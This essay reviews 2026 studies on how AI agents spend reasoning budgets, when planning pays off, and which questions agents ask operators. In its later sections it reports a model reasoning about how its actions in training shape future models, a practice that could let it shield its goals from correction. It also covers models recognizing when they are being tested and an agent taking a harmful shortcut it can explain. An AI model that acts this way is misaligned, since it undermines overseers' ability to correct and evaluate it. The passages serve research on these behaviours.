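A model that reasons for about the right length on a single question may still divide its effort badly among several. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models could see each question's point value and had one limit on their total reasoning. They could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were versions of the larger DeepSeek-V4.

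A planner following the rule would favor questions that offered many points for little work. These models mostly worked through the questions in order until they ran out of tokens. In exams of 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the amount of reasoning it received was −0.48, while the correlation with its points was only 0.11. The five smaller models did substantial work on 40% of the questions on average, and the DeepSeek models on less than 30%.

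Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered each model the best value, based on how many tokens it needed to solve each one separately. In ten-question exams, 59% of the questions a model worked on were among its best-value ones, the same share that random selection would give, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of the reasoning went into questions that the same model had failed to solve when given each one separately with a much larger budget. The models couldn't have predicted these failures with certainty, but they also seldom gave up in time to try an easier question.

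Telling the models to plan how they would use the budget made them spread it more evenly. The smaller models then worked on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, instead of 40%, but did not take the points into account any more than before. In those exams, every model scored lower than when the researchers asked each question separately with an equal share of the budget. The average difference was 5 percentage points, though some of it may have come from the distraction of seeing 20 questions at once.

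### When planning is worth the tokens

Planning can use up tokens that an agent needs for the work itself. In *The Organization of Inference*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured what a planning stage contributes when it shares a token budget with the work. Their agents tried to fix 40 faults in real software, and automatic tests checked each repair. Two models each attempted every fault three times, for a total of 240 attempts with each way of working.

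Some agents started the repair directly, while others first read through the code and wrote a plan. In one version of the planning setup, the planner could see the issue (the report describing the fault). In another, the agent saw the issue only when it began the repair.

| Way of working | Solved with 12,000 tokens | Solved with 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| Planning with the issue, then work | 45.6% | 82.5% |
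| Planning without the issue, then work | 29.2% | Not tested |

With a budget of 12,000 tokens, the informed planners used an average of 9,256 on planning, which left about 2,000 for the repair. In 67 of the 240 attempts, the agent never reached the repair stage. Planning lowered the success rate by 10 points at this budget, though that difference might be chance. With 24,000 tokens, planning left enough for the repair and raised the success rate by almost 30 points, which is too large a difference to be chance. Whether the same computation has positive or negative value can therefore depend on the budget.

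In a separate experiment, the planner had more tools but still couldn't see the issue. Doubling the budget raised its success rate from 36.2% to 51.2%, while direct work stayed at 59.6%. The larger budget made uninformed planning less harmful, but it still did worse than direct work.

The direct agents in that experiment used about 6,200 tokens on average under either limit. They were free to plan as they went, and at the higher limit they left nearly 18,000 tokens unused. The results for informed planning suggest that using some of those tokens could have led to many more successful repairs, so the agents probably stopped thinking too soon. The evidence comes from two models that are no longer among the strongest, and 35 of the 40 faults came from one software project, Django.

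Newer models also seem to benefit from being made to decide what to think about. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) added an explicit step in which the agent decides what work is worth doing next. Across three frontier models and four benchmarks, this agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of its budget, and often kept improving at budgets where direct control had stopped improving.

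### Which questions agents ask

An agent can get facts from people as well as from its own reasoning. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for the facts that matter. Its 43 tasks included planning routes, assigning staff and scheduling flights. In each task, an operator knew several facts missing from the agent's records and revealed them only in answer to specific questions.

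A solver calculated what it could cost the agent not to know each fact, as

Δ = min over plans of max { loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true }

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Δ is the greatest loss the agent risks with the safest plan available. Unlike the value of information, Δ doesn't require a probability for the fact. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, Δ is zero and it isn't worth asking about the fact.

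In a task about blending candy, for example, the records had the wrong prices for two ingredients. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit by $450 but left the best blend unchanged, so Δ was zero. Correcting the price of maltose changed the best blend. In a task with two vehicles, a limit of 25 minutes per ride made no difference on its own, but mattered once the agent knew the other missing facts. An agent that judged each fact separately would see no reason to ask about the ride limit.

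Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar ones that didn't. For instance, one vehicle's deadline might affect the routes while the other's didn't. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the useless ones before submitting a plan. A fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. The preference for useful facts disappeared on the larger tasks.

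In 58% of the tasks, the best performer, GPT-6.1 Sol, submitted a first plan that could not have been carried out. Its average loss was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when the researchers told it everything at the start, so its main difficulty was finding the facts rather than planning with them. It asked about eight questions per task, although the operator could send up to 15 messages. The experiment limited the number of messages but did not penalize their use, so it is a better test of which questions agents choose than of whether they stop asking at the right time.

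In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that has an agent ask a question only if the value of the information exceeds the burden on the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it did at least as well as the best rules the researchers could tune by hand, and it outperformed them by up to 1.36 units of utility when questions placed a high burden on the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) takes more of the decision away from the model. Language-model agents choose among suppliers, but a separate policy determines when each agent searches documents, works or asks a person. Researchers can thus make agents follow a version of the rule, but this isn't evidence that the models would follow it unaided.

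### Considerations from outside the task

Models sometimes consider things that nobody asked them to. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. They noticed this at the safety lab Apollo Research while reading transcripts of routine tests. The model considered, for example, that if it did something wrong, training might reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely. At other times, it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future.

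The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same kind of reasoning to keep training from changing those goals.

The finding shows that a model can reason about things well beyond its assigned task, but not how often this happens or whether it usually changes what the model does.

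Another factor is whether the situation is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models and reported that larger ones were better at recognizing tests, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) accepts that trend. But Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked at more sizes within each family of models and found no steady rise. Recognition went up and down with size in one family and fell in another. Manek also found that the models' internal activity usually distinguished tests from real use better than their answers did. A model can therefore hold information about its situation that it doesn't use when asked.

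### When people's reactions are worth modeling

The people an agent works with are a more ordinary factor from outside the task, and the rule applies to their reactions just as it does to the state of a bridge. If a coding agent succeeds whenever its code passes automatic tests, a colleague's opinion of the code has no causal path to success, so by the graphical test, knowing that opinion has no value, however high the stakes. If the colleague has to approve the code, predicting their objections may be worthwhile.

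Tang and colleagues' study shows one way reactions can matter. They had 19 people play the operator and recorded their replies when an agent submitted a wrong plan. In 43% of these replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the operator left out the fact only 7% of the time.

Suppose an agent's plan is wrong half the time unless it asks a question first, and asking loses 1 unit. If the operator explains the mistake, the agent can correct it without loss. Otherwise the job fails, and the agent loses 10 units. If the operator withholds the explanation 7% of the time, going ahead without asking loses an average of 0.5 × 0.07 × 10 = 0.35 units, so the agent shouldn't ask. If the operator withholds it 43% of the time, going ahead loses an average of 2.15 units, so the agent should ask.

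An agent that thinks the two kinds of operator are equally likely, and can't tell them apart, should always ask, which loses it 1 unit per job. If it could predict which kind it was dealing with, it would lose 0.675 units per job on average, a saving of 0.325. If learning to predict this took effort equivalent to 20 units, the agent would recover it after 62 jobs.

The main argument for expecting agents to model people more is that more of their success depends on whether people answer, approve or intervene as they take on longer jobs, that what an agent learns about people in one job is useful in many others, and that computation is getting cheaper. Richens and colleagues' theorem about what general agents must have learned also supports this expectation if an agent's goals depend on how people respond. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its world completely, and nobody can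 observe another person's intentions.

Higher stakes don't always strengthen the argument. If a failed job loses 100 units instead of 10, the agent in the example should ask first no matter which operator it has, so predicting the operator's reaction has no value.

The opposing argument is that most agents work under conditions in which people's reactions aren't worth modeling. If a task ends when the agent submits its code, the annoyance of whoever maintains that code next month falls outside the agent's planning horizon. A small token budget also leaves little room for modeling people. With 12,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues' agents probably did worse by planning even the repair, and thinking about a reviewer would have drawn on the same budget.

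Narrow rewards may matter most. In De Sabbata and colleagues' formula, a token that helps the model reach the correct answer can raise the reward by more than the length penalty lowers it, but a token about how the answer will affect the reader only adds to the penalty. A model trained this way may still know a great deal about people. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from letting that knowledge affect the choice. An agent that has long struggled with an obstacle might be able to explain the harm a shortcut would do and still take it, because it isn't using that knowledge to plan.

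These arguments apply to different jobs. An agent that fixes isolated faults for an automatic grader has little reason to model people, while one that negotiates purchases or manages a project for months would do badly if it didn't. But even when the reward depends on people, the agent doesn't have to predict their reactions. De Sabbata and colleagues note that training with standard reward models, which stand in for human preferences, tends to make reasoning longer. A model can learn to write at length from such training without considering what any particular reader would think.

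### Rule or habit

An agent that weighs benefits against effort should change its behavior when either changes, even in combinations it never met in training, while one that relies on habit will carry on as before. Fan and colleagues came close to testing this by rearranging their exams. They made the easiest questions worth the most points, so working through the exam in order was nearly ideal when those questions came first. When the hardest came first, the two DeepSeek models still largely worked from the top, although the point values were visible and taking them into account would have required almost no computation. Their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

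This is good evidence of habit, at least in how those models divide their effort, but the other results are more mixed. De Sabbata and colleagues' models reasoned more about harder questions, and three of Tang and colleagues' four models slightly preferred useful facts to useless ones. A habit can produce such patterns if thinking or asking helped with certain kinds of problem during training. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people may choose between strategies in much the same way, so such a habit can approximate the rule reasonably well. It is likely to fail where the current situation differs from training, and the preference for useful facts disappeared on the largest tasks. None of these experiments shows a model working out the value of a factor and then deciding whether to include it.

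Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning about future models is also a habit produced by training. They think it grew out of reasoning about what would earn a reward during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions receive. OpenAI has seen that, by the end of such training, models can reason elaborately, and sometimes wrongly, about what a task is testing or rewarding. Working out what earns a reward is useful during training, and a model may keep doing it elsewhere.

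Another possibility is that GLM-5.3 gives some weight to how later models behave. Its reasoning could then be worth the tokens even if it didn't help with the task. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right. If the reasoning is a habit, training can widen a planner's active model as well as narrow it, by adding factors that the rule would leave out.
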